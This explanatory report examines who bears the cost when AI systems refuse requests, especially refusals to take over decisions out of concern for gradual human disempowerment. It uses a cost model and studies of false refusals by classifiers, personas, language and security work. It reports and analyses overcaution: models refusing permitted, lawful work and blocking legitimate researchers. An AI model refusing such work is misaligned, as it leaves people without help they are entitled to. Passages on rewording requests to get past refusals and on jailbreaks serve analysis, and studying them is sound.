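# Who bears the costs when an AI refuses requests one at a time

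## Why an AI might refuse to take over a decision

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decline some requests. The familiar refusals are of dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. An AI system could also decline to make a decision that a person would otherwise have made, so that a person still makes it. Handing such a decision to an AI system is called *delegation*. When the system declines one particular request, judged by itself, that is a *per-request refusal*.

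When an AI refuses a request, the person who asked has to do the work by hand, hire someone, wait, or go without. An *ordinary user*, with little skill, time or money to spend on getting past the refusal, may lose the help. A *determined actor*, who badly wants the outcome and has the means, may reword the request or take it to another company's system. If so, refusals meant to protect human control mostly burden people who don't threaten it.

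### Losing influence a little at a time

The case for keeping decisions with people rests largely on a scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In it, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because, in one role after another, a machine does the job better or more cheaply and somebody hands the job over. This can happen without deliberate misuse or an AI system that breaks free and abruptly seizes power, which are the subjects of most writing about AI catastrophe.

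The argument starts from why these large systems serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, on this account, is that the systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has taken about 60% of GDP for over a century, so an economy that ignored what people want would lose its customers and workers. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier" states, which live off oil or similar income more than off taxes, to suggest what happens when that need weakens. Because the government depends less on its citizens, they have less influence over it. If AI does most of the work, elections can carry on as before while giving citizens much less power over the government.

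People would let this happen mostly because holding back puts them at a disadvantage. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that does not, and governments fear falling behind other governments. People also cannot rely on one part of society to rescue another. A state that taxes AI profits and shares them out may keep its citizens fed, but it then has economic leverage over people who used to have leverage over it. People may grow richer while deciding less and less, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, or they may struggle to secure basic needs, which it calls absolute disempowerment.

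The main point for refusals is that a single step can look innocent. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of human influence can continue while each AI system does what its specification asks, and people and institutions need only follow their local incentives. Describing this as a loss through many delegations, *each harmless by itself*, goes slightly further than the paper, which claims only that no single delegation has to be harmful for the total to be.

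This argument about the future rests on economic reasoning and historical comparison, and it has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe, where feedback only makes matters worse and nobody organises, changes their mind or fights back in a way that alters the course. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The criticism is partly fair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why those who resist lose out to those who do not. But it bears more on how likely the outcome is than on whether the mechanism exists, and Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible. A rule that made AI systems refuse certain delegations would be one form of the opposition that Jedlička finds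 missing.

### One appeals office and three instruments

Suppose a public office hears appeals from people whose welfare claims an agency has turned down. An officer reads each file, applies the rules and signs a decision. The office has a long backlog, so its manager asks an AI system to read the files and issue the decisions with no human sign-off. Suppose also that the AI is right as often as the officers are, that the law allows the arrangement, and that claimants hear back in days instead of months. The arrangement is then "harmless", which here means only that no particular decision leaves anyone worse off.

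Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be drawn to AI for the same reasons as the manager, because it works around the clock, applies policy more consistently, and over time may cost less than staff. They also point out that replacing human officials removes people who apply the law with their own judgment and whom others can question and hold to account. An AI system's reasoning may be too complex for a person to review, so the review may need another AI system. One office switching to AI hardly changes a country, but a whole civil service doing so might, even though each manager could truthfully say that theirs was only one office.

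*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. By that measure the manager of the appeals office, who wanted quick and correct decisions, has probably gained control, while the officers have lost some. Whether the public has lost any depends on whether it can still change how the office treats people, and a single office provides very little evidence about that. A defender of refusals therefore can't show the damage in this office alone, because any damage would come from the combined effect of many such cases.

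An AI system under a per-request refusal rule would decline the manager's request because it asks for a binding decision with no person signing off. The developer can build this rule in without a new law and without knowing how many offices are asking, which is a large part of its appeal. But judging each request by itself also means that the system doesn't track how much deciding people have already handed over, so it refuses the first office as firmly as the thousandth.

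A *cap* is a limit, set for everyone in a group, on how many decisions may be delegated. A government might let every appeals office delegate up to one case in five. Each manager might then delegate the simplest fifth of the files and leave the rest to officers. A cap limits the total directly, but somebody has to count delegated decisions across all the offices and have the authority to stop an office that exceeds its limit.

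With a *price*, the government charges a tax or fee for each unit of delegation or AI use, and the manager may delegate as many appeals as the office can afford. Offices that gain most from delegating will pay, and others will keep their officers. Economists use the term *incidence* for who ends up bearing the fee, which may not be whoever formally owes it. If an office pays the fee and then shortens its opening hours, claimants bear some of the burden. How much each instrument would cost different people depends on numbers given in later worked examples.

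Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies similar to caps and prices, including laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, and progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. They warn that every such measure means giving up something of value, and that the more is given up, the stronger the incentive to get round the measure. It also works much less well if few adopt it. They don't list refusals by AI systems themselves, but the same warning applies. *Coverage*, the share of available AI providers to which a refusal rule applies, is therefore important. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

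### What developers ask of their models now

Two of the largest developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover power and human control, but neither contains a rule against the benefits manager's request.

In its long statement of the values it hopes Claude will hold, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone trying to concentrate power illegitimately, Anthropic included, according to *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, a commentary on a personal blog. The commentary reports that Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The comparison fits the disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who count the ability of police and soldiers to refuse orders among the things that make a government depend on its people. A ruler with automated forces would be free of that check, and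 an AI system that refused to take part in a coup would restore some of it.

Anthropic also wants its models to respect human oversight of AI. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, lists being "broadly safe" first among its aims and explains it as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI. This protects people's ability to watch and correct the AI system. It leaves open whether an officer or a machine should decide a benefit appeal, so long as people can still check the machine.

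OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), opens with "red-line principles", under which nobody should ever use its models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and left the red lines unchanged. The revision reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

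OpenAI's guidance on supporting agency is a weak basis for turning the manager down, partly because OpenAI added it as a set of defaults. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. If the agency guidance works the same way, the person who wants to delegate can also switch off the AI's objection.

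In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what somebody really wants, or "what future society should choose". OpenAI writes that such a model undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user think again, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. At the appeals office, the model would presumably point out that no person will sign these decisions, ask whether the manager is content with that, and then do the work. Refusing outright, on the grounds that society would be better off with human officers, comes close to what the passage warns against, because the manager is also a human being and has decided to delegate.

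Two kinds of refusal can be defended as protecting human control: refusing a general who asks an AI system to plan the arrest of a parliament, and refusing a manager who asks it to clear a backlog. Both requests would move decisions away from the people who used to make them. The published rules are aimed at requests like the general's. Refusing the manager is largely a proposal, and developers have commercial reasons not to adopt it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, and public offices with backlogs are valuable customers. With few refusals of this kind to study, evidence about who bears the burden has to come mostly from refusals with other purposes, especially cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Those cases help show how people respond to a refusal, but they are less informative about how people would respond if an AI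 refused to take over their decisions.

### When the refused user has done nothing wrong

A perfect safeguard against weapons would stop only people who want to build them, and they would have no legitimate complaint. Real safeguards also stop some people with good reasons, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose. A refusal of a request that the rule was not meant to stop is a *false refusal*. A developer can regret false refusals and try to reduce them, while arguing that they must be accepted in order to stop the guilty.

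Even a perfectly accurate rule against delegation would block the benefits manager's request, and rightly, because the rule exists to stop requests like hers. Greater accuracy would therefore not help her or the claimants in her queue, who wait months for an answer and never asked an AI system for anything.

The person refused adds a little to a large harm, but her share is tiny and she cannot see the total. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, holding back on her own would achieve almost nothing. It is therefore hard to blame her, and the loss she bears when refused needs some justification other than that she deserves it.

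People accept rules of this sort elsewhere. In a drought, a water company may ban garden hoses, although no single lawn empties a reservoir. Most households put up with the ban because it saves water and their neighbours have to follow it too. They would be less willing if the owners of the biggest gardens in town could keep watering from private wells.

The explanation owed to a refused user is also odd. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ties fairness to the public's ability to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. An honest explanation to the manager would be that nothing is wrong with her request, but too many other people might make one like it. That would satisfy her only if she believed the others get the same answer.

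The *fairness case* for refusals is that one rule applies to every request, whoever makes it, so nobody gets to hand over decisions that others have to keep. Since everyone benefits if people stay in control, everyone can reasonably be asked to accept refusals.

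## How the cost of a refusal falls on a user

The cost of a refusal depends on what the user can do next, and a person with one request is often in a very different position from a company with a thousand. Their costs can therefore differ even when everyone faces the same rule, which is the basis of the fairness case. The simple model below is original to this report, and its dollar figures are illustrative.

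### A formula for the burden

Suppose an AI system refuses a request with probability *r*, and the user values the help at *v*. After a refusal, the user can give up and lose *v*, or try a *way round*. A way round is any means of getting the refused help, such as rewording the request, using another provider or getting an exemption. Trying one costs the user *k* whether or not it works, and it works with probability *s*.

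A user who tries pays *k* for certain and, with probability 1 − *s*, loses *v* as well. The expected loss from trying is *k* + (1 − *s*)*v*, which is smaller than *v* whenever *k* is less than *s* times *v*. In that case the user tries, and otherwise gives up. Before the user knows whether the system will refuse, the expected burden is therefore

*r* × min(*v*, *k* + (1 − *s*)*v*)

where "min" stands for the smaller of the two amounts. If the help is worth $20, and a way round costs $6 and works half the time, trying has an expected cost of $16 and is just about worth it. If the system refuses one request in four, the burden comes to $4 per request.

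The probability *r* can depend on small differences in how people ask. In tests for *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused one choice between a gamble and a sure option on 89% of calls when the gamble came first, and on 1% when the sure option came first. A safety filter was apparently reacting to the wording, so a user who happened to put the sure option first would hardly have noticed a restriction.

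The value *v* is what the AI adds to the user's next best option, which is often doing the task by hand. If a finished job is worth $100 to someone who could do it alone in an hour, a refusal loses that person an hour, not $100. Anthropic measures the benefit of its models this way, comparing an estimate of how long a person would need alone with how long the person and Claude took together. *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the analysis covered 100,000 conversations and found that work needing about 90 minutes went roughly 80% faster with Claude. If that means 18 minutes instead of 90, a refusal would cost someone whose time is worth $20 an hour about $24. But valuing time at a person's wage makes the losses of low-paid users look small, and a user who lacks the skill to do the job alone loses more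 than time.

The cost *k* includes money, such as a second subscription, and the time it takes to find a workaround and get it working. It also includes lost privacy, since going to another provider may mean giving a second company the same medical or financial records. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, similarly describes China's blocking of foreign websites as a tax that people pay in time or money to reach information. Roberts calls this tax regressive because the blocking mostly keeps out people who lack the time, knowledge or resources to get past it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, draw on the same idea to study AI refusals and point out that only the refused user sees a refusal. A person working alone may never learn that others got through.

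Organisations can often spread *k* over many requests. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe aggregators, services that connect a firm to many companies' models and let it name a fallback model for set conditions. If a refusal can trigger the fallback, getting past it takes almost no effort once somebody has set this up. Firms may still be reluctant to switch models. Over half used a single model in any given month, and *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on the aggregator OpenRouter, suggests that business demand for trusted leading models responds little to price.

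The formula leaves out annoyance: a user who easily gets the help elsewhere may still resent the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge AI responses and found that giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

### Nine hundred people and a hundred organisations

Suppose an AI system refuses every request, but users can pay for a workaround that always works. Each of 900 ordinary users wants to delegate one decision. The AI's help is worth $20 to each of them, and a workaround would cost $30. Another 100 organisations each want to delegate 1,000 decisions worth $0.50 apiece, or $500 per organisation. An organisation can pay $50 once for a workaround that covers all 1,000.

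The ordinary users give up, because they would have to pay $30 for $20 worth of help, and together they lose $18,000. Each organisation pays $50 to keep $500 worth of help, for a total of $5,000. Ordinary users therefore bear 78% of the $23,000 total cost. But the refusals prevent the delegation of only 900 decisions, all from ordinary users, or 0.9% of the 100,900 that somebody wanted to delegate. If the danger comes from the total number of decisions delegated, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, the refusals barely reduce it, and they cost about $26 for each decision that stays with a person.

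The organisations can get around refusals because of their scale. They value each decision less than ordinary users do, but the workaround costs them only five cents per decision. That cost also doesn't rise with their gains. If each decision were worth $5 to them, they would benefit ten times as much from delegating and still pay $50.

Now suppose that every provider applies the rule, rewording fails and nobody gets an exemption. The ordinary users still lose $18,000, but the organisations now lose $500 each, or $50,000 in all. The ordinary users' share of the total falls to 26%. All 100,900 delegations stop, at a cost of about 67 cents each. The total cost has nearly tripled, but none of the increase falls on the ordinary users, because the rule had already shut them out.

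### Changing the numbers

Several changes would bring the ordinary users' share below half. Each row after the first changes one thing in the original example.

| Case | Ordinary users lose | Organisations lose | Ordinary users' share | Delegations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $18,000 | $5,000 | 78% | 0.9% |
| No way round exists | $18,000 | $50,000 | 26% | 100% |
| Ordinary users' way round costs $4 | $3,600 | $5,000 | 42% | 0% |
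| Organisations' way round costs $400 | $18,000 | $40,000 | 31% | 0.9% |
| Organisations' way round works half the time | $18,000 | $30,000 | 38% | 50% |
| The system refuses one request in twenty | $900 | $2,500 | 26% | 5% |

A fairer division of the cost does not show that the rule is working. Ordinary users bear less than half of the cost once a workaround costs them less than about $5.56, but at that price everybody gets past the refusals, which then protect nothing. Organisations bear more than half once their cost rises above $180 each, but they keep delegating until it reaches $500. Between those two figures the burden looks more even, although people keep no more decisions than they did in the original example.

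An unreliable workaround has a larger effect. If it works for only half of the organisations, the other half pay $50 and still lose the help, so half of all the delegations stop. The organisations bear most of the cost once their chance of success falls below 74%. The formula has no separate variable for coverage because coverage affects *k* and *s*. As more providers adopt a refusal rule, the remaining providers become harder to find or less able to do the job.

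The row for one request in twenty is the oddest, because refusals there stop about 5,000 decisions, over five times as many as when the system refuses everything. An organisation has 50 refused decisions, worth $25 together, so it leaves them to its staff rather than pay $50 to get around the refusals. Once the system refuses more than one request in ten, each organisation's losses would exceed $50, so it pays for the workaround. Its cost then stays at $50 however strict the rule becomes, while the ordinary users' losses keep rising and overtake the organisations' when the system refuses about 28% of requests. This depends on refused requests staying refused. If users could resend them and soon have them accepted, mild rules would stop very little.

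### The comparison with a tax

Economists ask a similar question about taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the incidence of a tax depends on how prices, wages and contracts adjust to it. The standard answer is that the side of the market with fewer alternatives bears more. Economists measure how readily each side turns to its alternatives by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity it buys or sells changes when the price changes by 1%. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the buyers' share of a small tax in a competitive market as

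1 / (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

If buyers bear a share *b* of a $1 tax, the price they pay rises by *b* dollars and the amount sellers keep falls by (1 − *b*) dollars. Buyers cut back in proportion to *b* times the demand elasticity, and sellers in proportion to (1 − *b*) times the supply elasticity. Every sale needs a buyer and a seller, so the two cuts must match, and solving for *b* gives the formula. If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1.5, buyers bear 75% of the tax. With the elasticities swapped, they bear 25%.

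The organisations in the example fit the principle, since they lose little as long as they have an easy alternative. But the formula doesn't apply to refusals, because it divides a tax between buyers and sellers, while the example compares two groups of buyers. A buyer can also pay a tax and carry on, and the government can spend the money, whereas nobody receives what a refused user loses.

A closer match is a tax so high that it ends all trade. Weyl and Fabinger show that each side then loses everything it had gained from the market, so the side that gained more loses more. Under full coverage, the two groups of users likewise lose all they stood to gain from delegating, which is $18,000 for one group and $50,000 for the other.

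The burden of a cigarette tax can differ among buyers. Harding, Leibtag and Lovenheim (2012), in *The Heterogeneous Geographic and Socioeconomic Incidence of Cigarette Taxes*, found that the chance to buy across a state border changes how much of a tax is passed on in the price, and that the burden varies with household income and education. In the model in DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu (2010), *Excise Tax Avoidance*, a smoker deciding whether to cross the border compares the saving per pack, times the number of packs, with the distance. The formula above treats the decision to try a way round a refusal similarly. About 5% of the 29,377 smokers in their data had last bought cigarettes in another state, and graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to have done so.

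That last finding is surprising, since well-paid people usually have less time for errands. DeCicca and colleagues suggest that they already drive more for other reasons. Assuming one carton per trip, smokers behaved as though each mile cost them 8 cents, compared with a standard estimate of about 70 cents, presumably because many were also shopping or commuting. The equivalent for AI is *multi-homing*, or regularly using more than one provider. A firm that already pays for two models has done most of the work of switching before the first one refuses.

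*Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews evidence that elasticities often fail to predict who bears even ordinary taxes, and that who formally pays can matter where evasion is common. When France cut the tax on restaurant meals, the government wanted customers, workers and owners to benefit equally, but customers received about 13% of the benefit and the firms about 55%. The model of refusals is much cruder than the tax models Benzarti criticises, and it assumes that users know their options and choose the least burdensome one. It can help identify which facts to look for, but the 78% figure is not an estimate of what happens to real users.

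### Costs to other people

The formula counts only the user's own loss, but a refusal can also hurt people who never used the AI system, like the claimants waiting on the appeals office. Suppose one of the 900 ordinary users is an adviser who helps tenants. The AI's help with a case would save her $20 worth of time, and the quicker answer would be worth $40 to the tenant. She gives up when refused because the workaround would cost her $30, more than the $20 she would save, although she and the tenant together lose $60. If all 900 users were in her position, they and the people they help would lose $54,000, or 92% of the total.

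An organisation's clients are better off. It may pass the $50 on to them, as Faivre and Cen note firms can do with a tax, but spread over 1,000 cases that adds five cents to each bill. Some people on either side would also gain from a refusal, because they would rather have a person decide their case. The formula leaves out that gain too, along with whatever everyone gains from keeping humans in charge of decisions.

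Developers could limit harm to third parties by making their models refuse less often when those people have the most to lose. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a little evidence that this is possible, though from requests that raised questions about AI welfare and didn't involve delegation. It rates researchers' requests by how much a refusal would set back work on AI safety. Of five models, only Kimi ever refused or redirected the two highest-rated requests, and it did so less than 1% of the time. Most refusals were of low-rated experiments, such as one using a method that its inventors said might amount to torture. Those models could judge an experiment's purpose from the request itself, but a request to decide one tenant's case may not show how many other tenants are waiting.

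## Which users get refused

In the worked example, every user had the same chance of refusal, *r*, and the burden still fell unevenly. In practice, *r* also varies between users, depending on what they ask about, how they explain themselves and sometimes which language they write in. Most of the evidence so far comes from refusals with other purposes, such as preventing cyberattacks.

### Most refused requests are innocent

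If users send an AI system 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will refuse 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. About 92% of these 10,890 refusals are mistakes, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

The reason is the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful. When that share is this small, even a low error rate on harmless requests produces more refusals than there are harmful requests. Catching every harmful request would barely help, since 91% of refusals would still be false, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would help much more, but 53% of refusals would still be false.

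An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests come from people who work in biology or computer security, and that the filter refuses half of those requests and no other harmless ones. The average is still 1%. A virologist who loses $20 worth of help at each refusal, and can't get around the filter, loses an expected $10 per request. An accountant loses nothing and may not know that the filter exists.

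Applying this arithmetic to human control requires knowing how often people use AI in ways that threaten it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for one version of the problem in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from a week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for its potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really the user's own, or to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted actions, where someone hands over many decisions across different areas of life, was rarer but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

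At a rate of 0.076%, a million conversations would include 760 severe cases. The filter described above would catch 684 of them and wrongly stop about 9,990 other conversations, so 94% of its refusals would be mistaken.

But a rule against delegation would have a different target. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, and they rate the effect on the person in the conversation, not on society. They would probably not object to the benefits manager's request, because she knows the facts and is acting on her own values. If a rule aimed to stop every request like hers, the requests it targeted might be common and relatively few of its refusals might be mistakes, but the people it refused would still have done nothing wrong.

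### False refusals by current models

Developers report some false-refusal rates in *system cards*, which describe their tests of a new model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports sending the model harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them when it had no additional instructions. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to each conversation, it refused 0.34%, compared with 1.54% for Claude Sonnet 5.

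Fable's figure is well below the 1% in the example. Every test request touched on a sensitive subject, so the model itself presumably refuses an even smaller share of everyday requests. But Anthropic ran these tests without the *classifiers* it uses in the released product. These are separate programs that screen conversations and can block requests the model would have answered.

The classifiers affect people in some occupations much more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of an earlier version, Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist would therefore have been refused much more often than a novelist who paid for the same model.

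Anthropic has since narrowed the cybersecurity restrictions. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, though more than Claude Opus 5. It also lets users search for security flaws in source code, but still blocks searches of programs compiled into machine instructions, because attackers more often lack the source code. Anthropic expects to refuse some users who have harmless reasons to search compiled programs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest public model, Fable 5.2, also has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, although organisations in those fields can apply for a version intended for their work.

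*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the original release, defends the arrangement. It says that the safeguards divert about 5% of queries to the older model, and argues that the practical alternative was to use the older model for everything, so even a user who meets a false refusal is better off than if Anthropic had not released Fable. This is a good reply to someone whose requests rarely trigger the safeguards, but a weaker one to a biologist who gets the older model's answer to almost every question at work, because she gains little from the release while her colleagues in other fields gain a lot.

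Some false refusals result from efforts to stop more harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests that it should accept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 5.5 when tested without its classifiers. Of all the models tested, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic has temporarily given the Opus 5.5 classifiers a wider safety margin while it works on reducing their false alarms. In the meantime, much of the burden falls on people who defend computer systems.

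As models improve, developers can sometimes refuse fewer innocent users without letting more harmful requests through. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.53% of harmful test requests and Sonnet 5 to 99.20%, yet Fable's rate of false refusals was less than a quarter of Sonnet's. But Anthropic's figures pool all seven languages and do not separate users by education, income or occupation, so a model could still refuse some groups often despite a low average.

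### Education, language and identity

One leading model refused some people more often because of who they appeared to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, then compared the models' answers with those they gave without one.

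Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when given a biography of a less educated foreigner who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap. GPT-4 refused 0.03% with that type of biography and 0.19% without one, while Llama 3 refused 1.83% with it and 1.95% without one.

When the researchers read the refusals, they also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to the less educated users. In one refusal, Claude said the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. Claude correctly answered some of the refused questions for other users, so it was not refusing for lack of knowledge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged it from answering people it might mislead. A rule meant to protect human judgment could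 go wrong in a similar way if a model most often refused the people who seemed least able to judge for themselves.

These results are dated, and the experiment was artificial. The researchers used AI-written biographies to compare levels of education and English, and they warn that such biographies can exaggerate stereotypes. Few users give a chatbot their biography, although a system that remembers earlier conversations may have the same information. The gap also appeared in only one of the three models. The results show that a refusal rate can depend on a user's apparent education and background, but not that current models treat people this way.

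Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that the effect of identity tends to shrink as models become more capable. They tested 16 small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, asking each to label texts while adopting one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for a Black persona and 4.24% for an able-bodied one. But the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. Google's Gemma 2 models also went against the general trend, refusing more often than the first Gemma models. The personas were roles for the model to play rather than facts about the user.

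Language is a more realistic test because every user has to write in one. *HealMed* (2026) compared refusals of medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language from each model. GPT-4o refused in 16 of 3,600 responses (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only two questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. So a patient writing in Zulu was at a small disadvantage with GPT-4o, which the newer models nearly eliminated. *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so the rate of vague or unhelpful answers could still differ by language.

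### When an explanation makes refusal more likely

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models refused students defending computer networks more often when the students gave a good reason for a sensitive request. The students were competing in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The researchers analysed 2,390 conversations, each consisting of one request and one response, with three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). All the students had permission to do the work, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

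The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those with security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those without. They refused 21.8% of requests in which a student mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the request was for a defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. They refused 50.0% of requests that had both a security term and a statement of authorisation.

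On these figures, explaining a request honestly could raise a user's burden. If a student gives up after a refusal and loses $20 worth of help, the expected burden is $4.36 per request with a statement of authorisation and $2.32 without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation may draw attention to the request's sensitivity, or that it may resemble a *jailbreak*, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and a model usually can't check, so it could reasonably give such claims little weight. But if the claims count against the user, people do worse by being open about their purpose.

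The difference between 21.8% and 11.6% is only a correlation, however. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous, which the models might have refused anyway. The overall rate implies that only 5% or 6% of requests had a statement of authorisation, and about 5% had a security term. The group with both must therefore have been small, which makes the 50% figure less reliable than it looks.

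Campbell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task by rewriting refused requests to remove the signs of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the wording itself matters, but part of the fall may be due to chance. Refusals are probabilistic, as Guillaud (2026) explains in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the researchers had resent the refused requests unchanged, some would probably have succeeded.

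The rewriting could also change more than the authorisation. One student wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, to "train our cyber athletes" for a competition. The rewritten request described a "challenge" and said that the program would "enhance our skills". Llama refused the first request and answered the second, but it is hard to know which change led it to answer.

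The refusal counts are probably too high as well, because the researchers used software that looked for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 responses, the software identified 50% as refusals, while human readers identified 35%. The overcount affects the totals more than the comparisons, unless the software made more mistakes with one type of request than another.

Refusal rates varied widely with a student's job on the team. The models refused 43.8% of requests about *hardening* a system, which means configuring it to resist attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused none about analysing logs, the records of what a system has done. Two members of the same team could therefore face very different burdens, even though both had permission and used the same models.

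A student could not avoid being refused just by leaving out a few alarming words. Campbell and colleagues trained software to predict refusals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.572 when it used only security terms and statements of authorisation, compared with 0.827 when it used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. The AI models apparently responded to how closely a request resembled harmful ones, and defenders have to discuss the same things as attackers.

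A rule against delegation could penalise openness for a simpler reason. The benefits manager told the AI system that nobody would sign off its decisions, which is what the rule prohibits. A manager who asked for "recommendations" and then approved them all unread would be more likely to get help.

### People, governments and rules named in a request

A user's chance of refusal can also depend on which group the request mentions. A model shows *selective refusal bias* when it refuses a request about one group but accepts the same request about another. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a demand for an essay insulting a group, and inserted the names of 41 groups in turn. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican,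 Jewish or Muslim than when it was American, French or Taoist.

This experiment varied the people mentioned in the requests and gave the models no information about the user. The requests were malicious, so a refusal was usually the right response, and groups with low refusal rates got less protection. The results don't show that a Mexican user gets less help than a French one. That might follow if the models refused harmless requests about the same groups just as readily, since people often ask about their own community, but Khorramrouz and Levy did not test harmless requests.

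*VISTA* (2026) compares how often six models refused non-malicious requests about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of requests about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group. These figures again concern the person pictured, but a blind user who wants descriptions of family photographs could be refused more or less often depending on the family's ethnicity.

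Refusal rates can also differ by which government a request criticises. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, tested ten commercial models and reported the results in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments or leaders in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing the country's laws against insulting the monarchy.

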